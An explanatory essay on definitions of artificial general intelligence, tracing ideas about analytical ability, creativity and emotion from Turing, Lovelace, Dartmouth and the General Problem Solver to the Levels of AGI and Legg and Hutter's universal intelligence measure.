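# Definitions of Artificial General Intelligence: Analytical Ability, Creativity and Emotion

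## What do general, analytical, creative and emotional intelligence mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can handle a wide range of mental tasks at about a human level or above. Researchers broadly accept that description but disagree about which tasks belong in the range, whose performance sets the level, and whether the machine has to resemble a person in any other way. Almost every definition includes reasoning and problem solving. Some also include creativity and emotion, though people who leave these out do not always mean the same thing by the words.

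### Narrow and general systems

AGI is usually contrasted with narrow AI, a system for one task or a small family of tasks, however well it performs them. The chess program Stockfish is a clear example. It plays better than any human, and according to Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, from August 2025, it would also beat all the most advanced general-purpose models "without a doubt", but it can do nothing else. A large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which learns from large amounts of text to respond to what a user types) can draft a letter, fix a computer program, translate a recipe and play chess, though in 2025 such models played chess much worse than Stockfish.

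Goertzel (2023), in *Generative AI vs. AGI*, describes general intelligence as the ability to achieve varied goals in varied contexts, and observes that a narrow system usually needs a human to reprogram or reconfigure it after even a small change to its task. If the rules of chess changed so that pawns could move backwards, a programmer would have to rewrite parts of the chess engine Stockfish before it could play the new game. A language model could play it, though perhaps badly, with one extra sentence in its instructions.

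How badly it plays is a separate question from how many things it can attempt. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, the Google DeepMind paper that introduced the "Levels of AGI", keep the two apart. They call breadth "generality" and level "performance", and sort systems by both:

| Level | Threshold | Narrow example | General example, September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, a rule-based program of 1971 | ChatGPT |
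| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Apple's voice assistant | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, a grammar checker | None |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer | None |
| Superhuman | Better than all humans | Stockfish | None |

The percentiles compare a system with people who already have the skill, so a Competent writer of English must match the median adult who is literate and fluent in English, not the median human being. A general system is assigned a level if it reaches that level on most cognitive tasks, though it may be far better at a few. In 2023, ChatGPT already wrote short essays at the Competent level, but its mathematics was only Emerging. The empty cells reflect the state of AI that year, and language models have improved enormously since. In *Does AI already have human-level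 intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answer yes.

Sorting systems into only narrow and general is rather coarse. Google's 2025 article calls AlphaZero, which taught itself several board games, a "general game playing" model, whereas Morris and colleagues classify it as narrow. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) also grade generality, using five levels. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) presents their scheme as a correction to the yes-or-no split.

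Matching human performance is different from being like a human, though the phrase "human-level AI" tends to hide this. Morris and colleagues compare systems with people almost solely on scores. A system can qualify without thinking as people do, and without consciousness or feelings, because those concern the process behind a performance. Other definitions have demanded more. The first known use of the term AGI, in 1997, was for systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed. Judging by performance alone seems sensible because performance can be measured, but *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a critique of the assumptions behind AGI, fairly objects that this choice rests on a notion of what is useful, which leaves open who it is useful to and for what.

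Matching humans does not guarantee generality either. *Human ≠ AGI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) begins with a test of "very basic abilities" such as multiplying 317 by 913. A pocket calculator gives the answer, 289,421, at once, while most people need paper. Yampolskiy concludes that humans are not general intelligences and are broad only in the areas that human life requires. The psychologist Alison Gopnik goes further in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* (2024), denying that general intelligence exists in any form. She argues that different problems need different abilities and that some abilities conflict, as in young children, who learn quickly and flexibly but are poor long-term planners.

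If Gopnik is right, "general" can only mean "good at everything on this list", so the choice of tasks matters a great deal. According to the same article, Morris and colleagues do not specify which tasks to use, or how many separate a narrow system from a general one. They do say that the tasks should be ones people value, whether economically, socially or artistically. Whoever writes the list must still decide whether to include tasks such as writing a poem or consoling a friend.

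### Analytical, creative and practical intelligence

Psychologists have had a similar argument about human intelligence for more than a century. In one of the best-known attempts to broaden the definition, *The Theory of Successful Intelligence*, the American psychologist Robert Sternberg (2005) defines intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals in life, given one's society and culture, through a combination of analytical, creative and practical abilities. He criticizes conventional tests for measuring mostly memory and analysis.

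Analytical intelligence is the ability to reason, compare, evaluate and solve problems, mostly ones with a definite answer. Sternberg defines creative intelligence as the ability to cope with novelty and generate ideas. Practical intelligence is the ability to make ideas work in daily life. This may mean adapting to one's surroundings, changing them or leaving for better ones, and it often means persuading other people.

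Sternberg, Glaveanu and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-Intelligence*, give an example from the life of one co-author, whose daughter had sneaked her iPad into bed. He first used analysis to work out what she was doing with it, which was answering social-media posts. The creative part was coming up with a rule to prevent a repeat. If she took the iPad to bed again, she would lose it for the whole of the next day. The practical part was seeing that the rule would work on this particular child, because she used the iPad so much during the day that she would hate to be without it. The paper also includes wisdom, a later addition to the theory, which here meant applying the rule to her two siblings as well so that none of the children lost sleep.

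The example is trivial, as the co-authors admit, but it shows how someone could be strong in one ability and weak in another. A parent might diagnose the situation perfectly but think of nothing to do about it, or might think of an ingenious penalty that the child quickly gets around. Sternberg nevertheless holds that all three abilities use the same mental processes (noticing a problem, defining it, choosing a strategy and checking the result). The abilities differ in the kind of problem to which a person applies those processes.

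Sternberg's test items make the division more concrete but also show where it blurs. For analytical ability, students continue a number series or fill the gap in a pattern. For practical ability, they use a map to plan a route through an entertainment park. For creative ability, they solve analogies assuming that money falls off trees, or write an essay describing the ideal school. The analogies have correct answers, unlike the essay. Somebody could therefore build an AI benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) entirely from counterfactual puzzles and cite Sternberg to claim that it tests creativity, though to most people it would look like another test of reasoning.

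Sternberg's scheme has no separate part for emotion. He places social intelligence under practical intelligence, and he tested it by showing people photographs and asking, for instance, whether a man and a woman were a couple or posing as one. Psychologists disagree about whether people's scores divide into his three parts.

### The general factor and the map of abilities

A rival view builds on the finding that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The general factor, written *g*, is a statistical summary of that tendency. In the simplest model, which goes back to the English psychologist Charles Spearman in 1904, a person's standardised score on test $j$ is $x_j = \lambda_j g + s_j$, where $g$ is the person's standing on the common factor, $\lambda_j$ (the test's "loading") is how strongly the test is linked to that factor, and $s_j$ is the part of the score specific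 to that test. If *g* is all that two tests have in common, the correlation between them should equal the product of their loadings. In Spearman's school data, classics had a loading of about 0.96 and music about 0.65, which predicts a correlation of 0.62; the actual figure was 0.63. This result does not show what *g* is. McGrew (2023), in *Carroll’s Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, distinguishes psychometric *g*, the factor that a statistician extracts from a set of test scores, from theoretical *g*, a mechanism in the brain that would produce it and that nobody has yet identified. Accepting psychometric *g* therefore does not require accepting theoretical *g*. *Unsocial Intelligence* also draws a contrast between *g*, which summarises differences among people, and the "general" in AGI, which refers to the range of things one system can do.

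Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, sorts human mental abilities into three layers. The top layer is *g*. The middle layer contains broad abilities, including fluid reasoning, working memory, visual processing, processing speed and comprehension-knowledge (roughly, what a person has learned). The bottom layer contains narrow abilities, such as induction, which belongs to fluid reasoning in the version that *Intelligence across humans and machines* sets out. The number of abilities varies by version. *General Ability Level Moderates Cognitive–Achievement Relations for Mathematics* gives about eight broad abilities and more than 80 narrow ones, while *The inter-association between face processing, intelligence, and autistic-like nonverbal communication* gives nine and over 100. McGrew, who worked with both Horn and Carroll,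 recommends speaking of CHC theories in the plural, because Carroll defended *g* and Horn considered it a statistical abstraction that doesn't correspond to any ability. A test author brokered the joint name in 1999 as a convenience.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) bases its definition on this map, so abilities that psychologists have left off the map can also be missing from tests of AI. McGrew reports a proposal to add emotional intelligence to the map as a broad ability, and calls for research on how creativity relates to the production of ideas, which the map already covers.

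### Senses of creativity and of emotion

The standard definition of creativity is producing things that are both new and valuable. *The Revision and Application of Aurora in China*, a study of a test battery based on Sternberg's theory, gives originality and usefulness as the two basic criteria and mentions that researchers sometimes also require surprise. These criteria apply to the product. The creative process is the thinking that leads to the product, and either can occur without much of the other. Suppose the chess engine Stockfish searches millions of positions and finds a winning move that no human has ever played. The move is new and valuable, but many people would hesitate to call the search creative. Conversely, someone might list forty uses for a brick, none of them any good. This is divergent thinking, producing many different ideas in response to an open prompt, and it is the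 part of creativity that psychologists test most often.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later Google DeepMind framework, includes some of the creative process but does not score the creative product separately. Burnell and colleagues leave creativity out of the ten mental faculties on which they propose to test AI systems because they think the quality of a creative product is too subjective to isolate and score easily. But they do include cognitive flexibility, which covers generating a wide variety of distinct ideas, under executive functions.

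Emotion can mean three different things. Emotional skill is the ability to recognise, understand and respond well to emotions, whether or not one has any. Emotion as a control process is the role of emotion in setting priorities, interrupting activity and steering decisions. Felt emotion is emotion as conscious experience. The father with the iPad problem might have all three at once if he notices that his daughter is anxious about missing her friends' posts, his own alarm makes him drop everything to deal with the matter that night, and the alarm feels like something to him. The three usually occur together in people, which is why one word covers them all, but a machine could have just one. An engineer could build a robot that abandons its task whenever a danger signal crosses some threshold but is very bad at reading faces. Whether the robot felt anything would be a separate question.

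The computer scientist Paul Rosenbloom encountered these distinctions while working on Sigma, a cognitive architecture (a design for the fixed machinery of a mind). In *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space*, Rosenbloom (2023) recalls trying to go beyond having Sigma reason about emotions by letting emotion change how it thinks. He judges that this still fell short of feelings, which he defines as sensations that "truly matter" to whoever has them, and says it remains unclear what is missing and how it might apply to artificial beings. He still includes feelings in "full-spectrum intelligence", the broadest of his three levels of intelligence.

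So a definition can include one sense of a word and omit the others. Morris and colleagues do not require sentience, which they describe as the ability to have feelings. Yet they criticise OpenAI's definition of AGI, which is based on economically valuable work, partly because it may miss artistic creativity and emotional intelligence. These positions are consistent because they would like a definition to capture emotional skill without requiring felt emotion. Burnell and colleagues partly cover emotional skill by including social cognition, the ability to interpret social information and respond appropriately, among their ten faculties.

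Many, though not all, definitions of AGI centre on analytical ability. People who favour these narrower definitions argue, for example, that creative products are hard to score and that feelings concern how a system works more than what it can do. Some would add that creativity and emotional skill will follow once a machine reasons well enough. These may be good reasons, but they may also partly reflect the field's long-standing preference for problems with checkable answers. Settling this requires evidence about whether these abilities can occur without one another in people and in machines, which definitions alone can't provide.

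## How did the goal of a general-purpose thinking machine arise?

Arguments about thinking machines involved both creativity and emotion before artificial intelligence had a name. On 9 June 1949 Geoffrey Jefferson, a neurosurgeon at Manchester, gave a speech comparing computers with the human brain, according to History of Information's *Neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson Discusses the Differences between Computers and the Human Brain*. The British Medical Journal printed it that year as *The mind of mechanical man*. Jefferson knew of the Manchester "Baby", an early computer that kept its program in its own memory, and probably of the work of Alan Turing, the mathematician who had become chief programmer on the Manchester project in 1948. Turing replied to the speech in 1950.

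### Jefferson's sonnet and Turing's game

Jefferson would not agree that a machine equals a brain until it could write a sonnet or compose a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt", and know that it had done so. He doubted that any mechanism could feel pleasure at its successes, grief when its valves fused, or anger when it couldn't get what it wanted. He dismissed artificial signals of such feelings as "an easy contrivance". He therefore required a creative work, thinking that produced it, and felt emotion that drove the thinking.

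Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed a test based on an "imitation game". In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part. He predicted that in about fifty years a computer would play so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70 per cent chance of identifying it after five minutes.

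Because the contest is typed, looks, voice and strength don't count, but the questions can cover almost any subject. Turing's sample exchange begins with a request for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, a railway bridge in Scotland. The imagined witness declines, saying it never could write poetry. A machine could evidently pass without writing any, as many people could. Asked next to add 34,957 and 70,764, the witness pauses for about 30 seconds and gives 105,621, which is 100 too low. Turing doesn't mention the error there, but he later explains that a machine playing the game would make deliberate mistakes, because perfect arithmetic would give it away. The witness then solves a chess problem.

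Turing replied to Jefferson that other people can't prove they feel either, because the only way to be certain that a machine or a person feels is to be that machine or person. Rather than argue about this forever, he said, we follow "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He suggested questioning the machine about its sonnet, as an examiner questions a student to find out whether the student has understood something or learned it by rote. In his example, the examiner asks why the sonnet has "a summer's day" and not "a spring day", and the machine answers that "a spring day" wouldn't scan. It agrees that "a winter's day" would scan, but says nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, and that Mr Pickwick, Dickens's genial hero, would not mind the comparison. The machine answers that people mean a typical winter's day, not a special one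 like Christmas.

Answering like this takes some knowledge of how people feel about winter, compliments and Christmas, which is part of emotional skill, but it doesn't obviously require feeling anything. Jefferson could fairly have replied that he had reason to credit other people with feelings because their brains were like his own, and that this reason didn't extend to a machine made of valves. Turing's argument doesn't really overcome this objection. It supports the more modest conclusion that a test can be useful without settling whether a machine has feelings, and Turing himself said that consciousness was still mysterious.

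Turing was less patient with a list of other things machines supposedly could never do, such as be kind, have a sense of humour, fall in love or enjoy strawberries and cream. He thought somebody might manage to build a machine that enjoyed strawberries and cream, but that trying would be "idiotic". But he granted that the inability mattered a little, because it would make it harder for people and machines to be friends the way people are with one another.

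### Lovelace's objection and the child machine

Ada Lovelace had raised a different objection in an 1842 memoir on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the Engine had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. Her objection is about creativity, so it would apply even if machines had feelings.

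Turing had several replies. Lovelace had seen no evidence of originality in the Engine, but that did not prove machines could never be original. People might also be less original than they seem, since nobody can be sure that his "original work" didn't grow from something he was taught. And machines often surprised Turing, usually because he had been hurried and slipshod in working out what they would do.

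That last reply is amusing but rather weak, because things that create nothing can also surprise us. Turing expected a critic to say that the surprise came from a creative act in his own mind, so the machine deserved no credit. He could only answer that the same would be true of a surprise from a person or a book. His better argument was against the assumption that once we know some facts, we immediately see everything that follows from them. We do not, so a machine that only works out consequences can still find things its programmer did not foresee, although they may not be worth finding.

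His most promising answer was a machine that learns. Turing reckoned that about sixty programmers, working steadily for fifty years, could write a program that played the imitation game, but he wanted a quicker method. He proposed writing a simpler program, similar to a child's mind, and educating it. The teacher would often have little idea what was going on inside the machine, so it would be strange to say that it could do only what he knew how to order. Turing also recommended including a random element. His example was a search for a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. Counting up from 51 works well enough here, reaching the only answer, 81, on the thirty-first try. But he thought random search would be better for learning, where there are probably many good solutions and a systematic search might first have to get through a huge region containing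 none.

Turing proposed to educate the machine partly through rewards and punishments. A reward signal would make it more likely to repeat whatever led up to the signal, and a punishment signal less likely. These definitions, he wrote, "do not presuppose any feelings on the part of the machine". The method is arguably a crude version of emotion as a control process, without the feeling. Turing did not expect it to achieve much on its own. He pointed out that a child who had to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be very sore by the end, so the teacher also needed "unemotional" channels such as language.

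Turing wrote that he hoped machines would eventually compete with men "in all purely intellectual fields". Some people wanted to start with chess, while others preferred to give the machine good sense organs and teach it English. Turing thought both approaches were worth trying. The phrase "purely intellectual" describes a narrower goal than his sample conversation about winter and Mr Pickwick suggests.

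### Creativity at Dartmouth

Computers were already general-purpose machines in one respect. Turing explained that a digital computer with enough storage and speed can imitate any machine that moves between distinct states, so a new job requires a new program but not a new computer. McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) wrote in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* that computers might be too slow and have too little memory to simulate many higher functions of the brain, but that the main obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have".

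The four proposers were John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon. They wanted ten men to spend two months at Dartmouth College, in New Hampshire, in the summer of 1956, and they asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500. Their starting conjecture was that people could describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. McCarthy and colleagues then listed seven topics:

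1. Automatic computers
2. Programming a computer to use language
3. Neuron nets
4. The theory of the size of a calculation
5. Self-improvement
6. Abstractions
7. Randomness and creativity

In the three-sentence entry on creativity, the proposers offered a "fairly attractive and yet clearly incomplete conjecture" that some added randomness separates creative thinking from competent but unimaginative thinking. They said intuition must guide the randomness, as it does in an educated guess.

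Rochester, who worked at IBM, planned to spend the summer on this problem. In a statement attached to the proposal by McCarthy and colleagues, he asked how he could make a machine "which will exhibit originality in its solution of problems". He drew on the psychologist Kenneth Craik's theory that the brain builds small working models of the world and uses them to predict what an action will do. If the prediction matches the goal, the person acts. This usually works because the surrounding culture has already supplied the method. But when nobody has solved the problem before, every reasonable action fails because the model is slightly wrong, and the person has to change the model in a way their training would not suggest.

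Rochester knew that pure randomness would not work, because a computer that executed a random instruction once every 10,000 steps would soon produce chaos and then probably stop. He was interested in how people fail, because someone who is half asleep or slightly drunk tends to say things that almost make sense, whereas a faulty computer is as likely to get the first digit of a number wrong as the last. He suggested that small errors in the brain might introduce randomness in just the right way. He also preferred randomness to trying the most likely ideas first, because when many scientists attack a problem, random choices lead them to try different things without coordinating every step. He admitted that he had not proved that randomness was necessary.

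Creativity was on the agenda, and Rochester, one of the four organisers, meant to work on it. But his examples are unsolved problems, where the goal exists beforehand and people can tell whether they have reached it. Someone writing a sonnet has no such goal, or at least none that anyone could write down in advance. Shannon counted writing music among the most advanced human activities, along with proving theorems and playing chess, but he proposed to begin with much simpler things.

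Emotion is not one of the seven topics. Rochester came closest to discussing it when he wrote that "internal habits or drives" help to define the problem a person sets out to solve. He did not say where a machine would get its drives, and he does not seem to have considered this a difficulty.

### What "general" meant in the General Problem Solver

*A General Problem-Solving Program for a Computer* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1959) described the General Problem Solver, or GPS, as part of an investigation into "intelligent, adaptive, and creative behavior". Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon had earlier written the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in symbolic logic using rules of thumb closely tied to that subject. To improve on it, they asked college students to think aloud while solving logic problems, and wrote GPS to imitate what the students said and wrote down.

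The central method is means-ends analysis, which turns each obstacle into a smaller goal. Newell and colleagues illustrated it with a parent who wants to take his son to nursery school. The difference between what he has and what he wants is distance. A car reduces distance, but his won't start without a new battery. A repair shop has batteries, but he has to telephone to tell the staff he needs one.

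GPS does this with "objects" (the states of a problem) and "operators" (the permitted ways of changing one state into another). It compares the present object with the desired one, finds the most important difference, and looks for an operator that affects differences of that sort. If it can't yet apply the operator, it sets itself the goal of making the operator applicable, and so on. In one example GPS starts from "R is true, and if P is false then Q is true", and has to reach "Q or P is true, and R is true". In symbols, it must turn $R \land (\lnot P \rightarrow Q)$ into $(Q \lor P) \land R$:

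| Present expression | Difference from the target | Change made |
|---|---|---|
| $R \land (\lnot P \rightarrow Q)$ | R is on the left, not the right | Swap the two sides |
| $(\lnot P \rightarrow Q) \land R$ | "If–then" where the target has "or" | Rewrite "if not P, then Q" as "P or Q" |
| $(P \lor Q) \land R$ | P and Q are in the wrong order | Swap P and Q |
| $(Q \lor P) \land R$ | None | Stop |

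The table leaves out a failed attempt. At the second line, GPS first tries a different rule but drops it because applying it would require removing a difference just as hard as the original one. Including this attempt, the program creates 16 goals. It needs 33 to prove the trigonometric identity $(\tan x + \cot x)\sin x \cos x = 1$.

GPS was general because Newell and colleagues had separated the method of solving problems from the subject matter. The same method could work on logic or trigonometry, and in principle on chess, where positions are the objects and legal moves are the operators. But a person first had to supply the objects, the operators, the kinds of difference and a ranking of those differences by importance. In the logic example, the programmers also supplied a table showing which rules affected which differences, though they thought it would be easy to have GPS work this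 out itself. *GPS*, a textbook chapter on the program, sums up the ambition as solving any problem "given a suitable description of the problem". Much of the intelligence may lie in producing that description, such as noticing that the parent's problem is a flat battery.

The creative behaviour that Newell and colleagues hoped to explain therefore had to take the form of a search towards a stated goal, a view they defended elsewhere. GPS has no counterpart to emotion, which might help a person decide which of several problems to deal with first. It is given both its main goal and the ranking that determines what it works on. The human evidence came from students doing logic exercises in a laboratory, a setting unlikely to reveal much about emotion.

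The same chapter, *GPS*, quotes Simon announcing that there were now machines "that think, that learn and create", but the GPS program itself never solved real-world problems.

### The turn to specialised systems and back

According to *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction to the field by the AI researcher Pei Wang (2007), most AI researchers gradually moved from general-purpose systems to particular problems and special-purpose solutions during the 1970s and 1980s, partly because the original goal had proved so difficult.

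The two kinds of work had overlapped for some time. *Proposal for Continuation of the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Project* (McCarthy, Samuel and colleagues, 1969) requested $1,975,859 for eighteen months of research, in a joint application with Heuristic DENDRAL, a project to build a program that inferred the structure of molecules from chemical data. McCarthy's part of the application included broad topics such as the theory of representation, while DENDRAL was for chemists. A program like DENDRAL could be useful without a sense of humour or the ability to discuss anything else.

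Researchers did not necessarily give up the larger ambition. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks that human-level intelligence attracted most people to the field for its first sixty years, and Brooks (2018) attributes the lack of success to the difficulty of the goal. Newell certainly kept pursuing it. *In Pursuit of Mind* (1992), published after his death, describes a career spent on a single question, the nature of the mind. GPS eventually led to Soar, his design for a complete cognitive system.

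According to Wang, calls for general-purpose research reappeared between about 2004 and 2007, inside and outside the mainstream. Around 40 researchers attended a workshop on artificial general intelligence in 2006, and regular conferences followed from 2008. Many of the researchers regarded AGI as the original AI under a new name, with the "G" added because others now used "AI" for work on specific problems.

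### Two definitions of AGI

Mark Gubrud, of the University of Maryland, had already used the name in a 1997 draft paper for a talk. The paper, *Nanotechnology and International Security*, argues that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI could set off a dangerous arms race. If machines could fully automate military production, countries of roughly equal strength would feel pressure to be the first to start building up their arms. Gubrud was therefore interested in machines that could replace people in running a mine or a factory, flying an aeroplane, analysing intelligence data or planning a battle.

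Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin did not know of this when they needed a title for a book about AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that their working title was "Real AI", which he knew would be too controversial. He told MIRI, an AI research institute, that narrow AI was also real AI in its own way. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love the phrase, but nobody had a better one. He places the exchange in about 2002, while Burnell and colleagues, who include Legg, date it to 2001. Accounts of the book's publication date also vary, from 2005 to 2007.

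The obvious alternative was "strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil was using at the time. Goertzel and Pennachin disliked the implication that existing systems were weak, since the computer Deep Blue was a strong chess player. They also knew that philosophers used "strong AI" in connection with John Searle's arguments about whether a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. A different name kept the new field out of that dispute. Goertzel liked the similarity between "artificial general intelligence" and *g*, the psychologists' term for general intelligence, but he conceded that no real system would ever be completely general.

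Burnell and colleagues quote both early definitions. Gubrud described systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can acquire and reason with general knowledge, and can be used almost anywhere an operation would otherwise need human intelligence. Goertzel and Pennachin wanted systems with "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" that could handle many kinds of hard problem in different settings and learn to deal with unfamiliar ones.

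| | Gubrud, 1997 | Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with humans | At least equal to the brain in complexity and speed | None |
| Knowledge | Acquires, manipulates and reasons with general knowledge | Not mentioned separately |
| Learning | Only as acquiring knowledge | Learns to solve problems unknown to it when built |
| Usefulness | Can stand in for human intelligence in nearly any operation | Not mentioned |
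| Autonomy | Not mentioned | Autonomous self-control |
| Self-understanding | Not mentioned | A reasonable degree |
| Creativity | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Emotion | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Some machines would meet only one of the two definitions. A system that ran factories and planned battles on command, with no understanding of itself, might meet Gubrud's definition but not Goertzel and Pennachin's. A self-directed system that learned steadily but thought much more slowly than a person could meet Goertzel and Pennachin's but not Gubrud's.

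Neither definition rules out creativity or emotional skill, and both may indirectly require some. Planning a battle can require an idea the enemy has not thought of and some sense of when frightened soldiers will run. Learning to solve new problems resembles Rochester's originality but requires less. For example, a schoolchild learning to solve quadratic equations uses a method thousands of years old on problems that are new to her.

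The later definition also describes a more general system than GPS. Wang quotes another 2007 publication, in which he and Goertzel explained that a general system has "the potential to solve any problem in any domain, given proper experience". GPS needed a person to describe each new subject to it, whereas an AGI was supposed to learn the subject for itself, much like Turing's child machine.

### How creativity and emotion left the definitions

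Felt emotion is the only one of these that someone set aside at a known time and for a stated reason. In 1950, Turing argued that a test of thinking need not settle whether the machine feels anything. It is less clear how much his argument influenced later researchers. Neither the Dartmouth topics nor the account of GPS includes an argument against emotion, and the researchers may just have been thinking about other things.

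Creativity seems to have faded from the goal. It was an explicit aim in 1955 and 1959 but was gone from the wording by 1997, and no one argues for removing it in these texts. Generality itself was out of favour for much of the time in between, so fewer people had reason to write down what a general intelligence should include. Based on these documents, I think a likelier explanation is that creativity had already come to be seen as a kind of problem solving.

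Rochester and the designers of GPS both treated creativity as a kind of problem solving. Anyone who shared their view would see no need to list creativity separately in a definition that already mentioned solving new problems. This view fits scientific discovery tolerably well, but it leaves out Jefferson's sonnet, because nobody can specify the desired result and then measure how far away it is.

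AI researchers never entirely dropped the idea of emotion as a control process. Simon wrote about it in the 1960s, and Minsky, one of the four Dartmouth proposers, published *The Emotion Machine* in 2006. Wang counts Minsky's book among those that helped revive interest in general-purpose AI. Yet his list of the cognitive functions that an AGI should have includes learning, reasoning, decision making, problem solving, perceiving, acting, communicating, "etc.", without mentioning emotion.

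## How is general intelligence defined by goals, learning or work?

By 2007 researchers had a name for AGI and two short descriptions of it, but no agreed way to tell whether a machine had achieved it. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed adding up how well a machine achieves goals. François Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently it learns. Nils Nilsson, and later OpenAI, looked at the work it could do, and a team at Google DeepMind compared its scores with people's. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, sorts definitions by what each counts as an achievement and argues that the best-known measures are separate quantities.

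### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) collected ten definitions of human intelligence, including Sternberg's, and looked for what they had in common. They concluded that intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts, such as a person, a dog or a program. An environment is whatever the agent acts on, and it returns observations and a reward, a number showing how well the agent is doing.

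In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, someone tosses two 50-cent coins and a player guesses whether there will be 0, 1 or 2 heads. A player who guesses right keeps the coins. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess 1, which is right half the time. If they are heavily biased, an intelligent player eventually notices and changes the guess. The player is the agent, the coin-tossing is the environment, and the reward is a dollar or nothing. They think almost any game, problem or test fits this pattern.

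Their formula for the universal intelligence of an agent is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, treated as a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- $\mu$ is one environment, treated as a rule that gives the probability of each possible observation and reward.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
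- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of that environment, which halves with every extra bit.
- $\Upsilon$, a capital upsilon, is the agent's overall score.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The polynomial $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also fits the first four numbers, but its next value is 58. An intelligence test would mark 58 wrong, so such tests reward people for preferring simple explanations, just as the weights in the formula reward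 agents.

Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 2, 4 and 6 bits. Their weights would be 1/4, 1/16 and 1/64.

| Agent | Reward at K = 2 | Reward at K = 4 | Reward at K = 6 | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist in the simplest environment | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Strong generalist | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | about 0.26 |
| Weaker generalist | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | about 0.20 |
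| Specialist in the most complex environment | 0 | 0 | 1 | about 0.02 |

A generalist does not always outscore a specialist. The simplest environment has about three quarters of the total weight, so a generalist has to score more than about 0.76 in every environment to beat the agent that specializes in it. But a generalist scoring only 0.05 in every environment would beat the agent that specializes in the most complex one. Legg and Hutter give the chess computer Deep Blue a very low score because chess takes many bits to describe, which makes its weight small, and Deep Blue does badly at everything else. They rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action and, nine times out of ten, repeats whatever has worked best.

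Nobody can calculate an exact score with the full formula. The sum has infinitely many terms and, more fundamentally, there is no general way to compute $K$. To confirm that a program is the shortest one for something, you would need to know what every shorter program produces. Some programs run forever, and Turing proved in the 1930s that no general method can identify which ones. You can therefore find a short program without knowing whether a shorter one exists.

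Legg and Hutter reply that a definition does not have to be a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant pattern, although nobody can check for every pattern. If they defined randomness by a fixed list of tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. For practical purposes, Legg and Hutter suggest trying an agent on a large sample of environments and replacing $K$ with a computable measure that also accounts for a program's running time. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, tried to turn the definition into a usable test.

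A more serious objection is that the weights depend partly on the "reference machine", roughly the programming language used, because it affects the length of a program. Changing the reference machine changes $K$ by no more than a fixed amount, but this can still change scores substantially. If another language needed six bits for the first environment above and two for the third, the first specialist's score would fall from 0.25 to about 0.02, while the strong generalist would still have 0.26. Legg and Hutter admit that such changes can alter the ranking of agents. They expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines, provided the reference machine is simple, but they had not found an elegant solution.

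Other critics doubt that simplicity should set the weights at all. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, cite universal intelligence as an example of presenting a value-laden goal as a purely technical one. Legg and Hutter argue that computation doesn't belong to any particular culture, whereas a list of test questions reflects what its writers think important. This is a decent answer to the charge of cultural bias, but it doesn't make the measure neutral, because giving most of the weight to simple environments is still a decision about what matters.

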